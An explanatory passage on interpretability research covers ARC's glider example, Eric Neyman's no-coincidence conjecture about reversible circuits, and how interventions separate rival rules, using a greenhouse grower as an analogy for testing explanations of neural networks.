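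ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses an imaginary example to show what an explanation should do. Scientists watch two cells, A and B, in Conway's Game of Life. Each cell switches on in 0.1% of time steps. If the cells were independent, B would switch on exactly 100 steps after A in about 0.0001% of time steps, but the scientists see this in 0.01% of them. Many of these events happen because a small moving shape, called a *glider*, travels from A to B. A rough calculation from the chance that a glider forms gives a rate of 0.004%, forty times the rate expected from coincidence.

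The scientists can also use the explanation to judge individual cases. If a glider formed and nothing blocked its path, they can attribute the event to the glider. Otherwise they can call it a coincidence or look for a different cause. An explanation could similarly show whether a model made a correct prediction for the usual reason. ARC acknowledges that the method may wrongly reject a normal glider that formed in an unusual way, and doesn't yet know how to extend it to complicated systems.

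In February 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC published a precise version of the idea in *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle*. It concerns *reversible circuits*, which turn strings of bits into strings of the same length so that the output always determines the input. Such a circuit on strings of 3n bits may have the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

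For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs randomly, about one in 1,024 of these would produce an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of finding none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁴. A circuit might have no such cases for a simple reason. For example, it might always flip the last bit and make no other change to it, so that a final zero always becomes a one. Anyone can confirm this from the circuit's design without trying a million inputs.

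Neyman's *no-coincidence conjecture* is that an efficient checking program exists that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has the property, there is a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts.
- For at least 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no explanation that the program accepts.

The program may make mistakes about the remaining 1%, so an accepted explanation doesn't have to be a proof. If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would imply that NP = coNP. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

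The conjecture was open when Neyman published it. Refuting it outright would require a proof that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, an efficient program could check the property directly, and almost no random circuit would pass. A weaker refutation could rely on an unproved assumption, such as the security of some form of encryption. But disguising a circuit isn't enough to produce a counterexample, because the explanation can include the original circuit and the steps that disguised it, much like publishing the seed of a pseudorandom generator.

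A proof of the conjecture would give researchers some reason to expect that striking behaviour has an explanation they could check. It wouldn't tell them how to find the explanation, and the search might take far too long. The conjecture also concerns one property of reversible circuits, so applying the idea to trained networks would need further argument. If the conjecture turned out to be false, some circuits would have extraordinarily unlikely properties with no such explanation, and ARC would have less reason to hope for a general method of explaining networks.

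### Tests that separate rival rules

Even without a complete explanation, the grower can make progress on the rule claim by looking for cases where the rival rules disagree. To tell the window rule from the warmth rule, she could put a heater under some trays far from the window and cool some near it.

Suppose the true rule, whichever it is, holds for each tray with 95% probability, independently of the others. If she sows five trays on which the rules disagree and all five agree with the warmth rule, that result is about 2.5 million (19⁵) times as probable under the warmth rule as under the window rule. If she used ordinary trays and the rules disagreed on only one in a thousand, she would need about 5,000 trays to find five on which they disagreed.

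An intervention should change as little else as possible. If the heater also dries the soil, the grower can't tell whether warmth or dryness made the difference. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a similar precaution for planetary networks, which is to use pairs of test systems that differ in one parameter and share all other random settings. To test whether a network learned Newton's law or the ellipse rule, researchers could add a massive second planet whose pull bends the first planet's path away from an ellipse.

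When she can't intervene, the grower can test the rule in a greenhouse with its pipe along the back wall, but she needs to check that the true rule should still hold there. If the second greenhouse also uses a different seed variety, a failed prediction may mean only that the new seeds have different needs. If the window rule fails with the same seeds and enough water, that is strong evidence against the rule claim. If the warmth rule succeeds, it beats the window rule, but a third rule that she hasn't considered may make the same predictions.

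She should also write down what each rule predicts before she sees the results. Otherwise she can adjust the rule that predicted badly, perhaps by adding an exception for greenhouses with pipes along the back wall, so that it fits the results as well as the other. Researchers can test explanations of networks in the same way. A researcher who thinks a network adds numbers by placing them on five circles can calculate which wrong answers should become more common when one circle is removed, record them, and then remove the circle.
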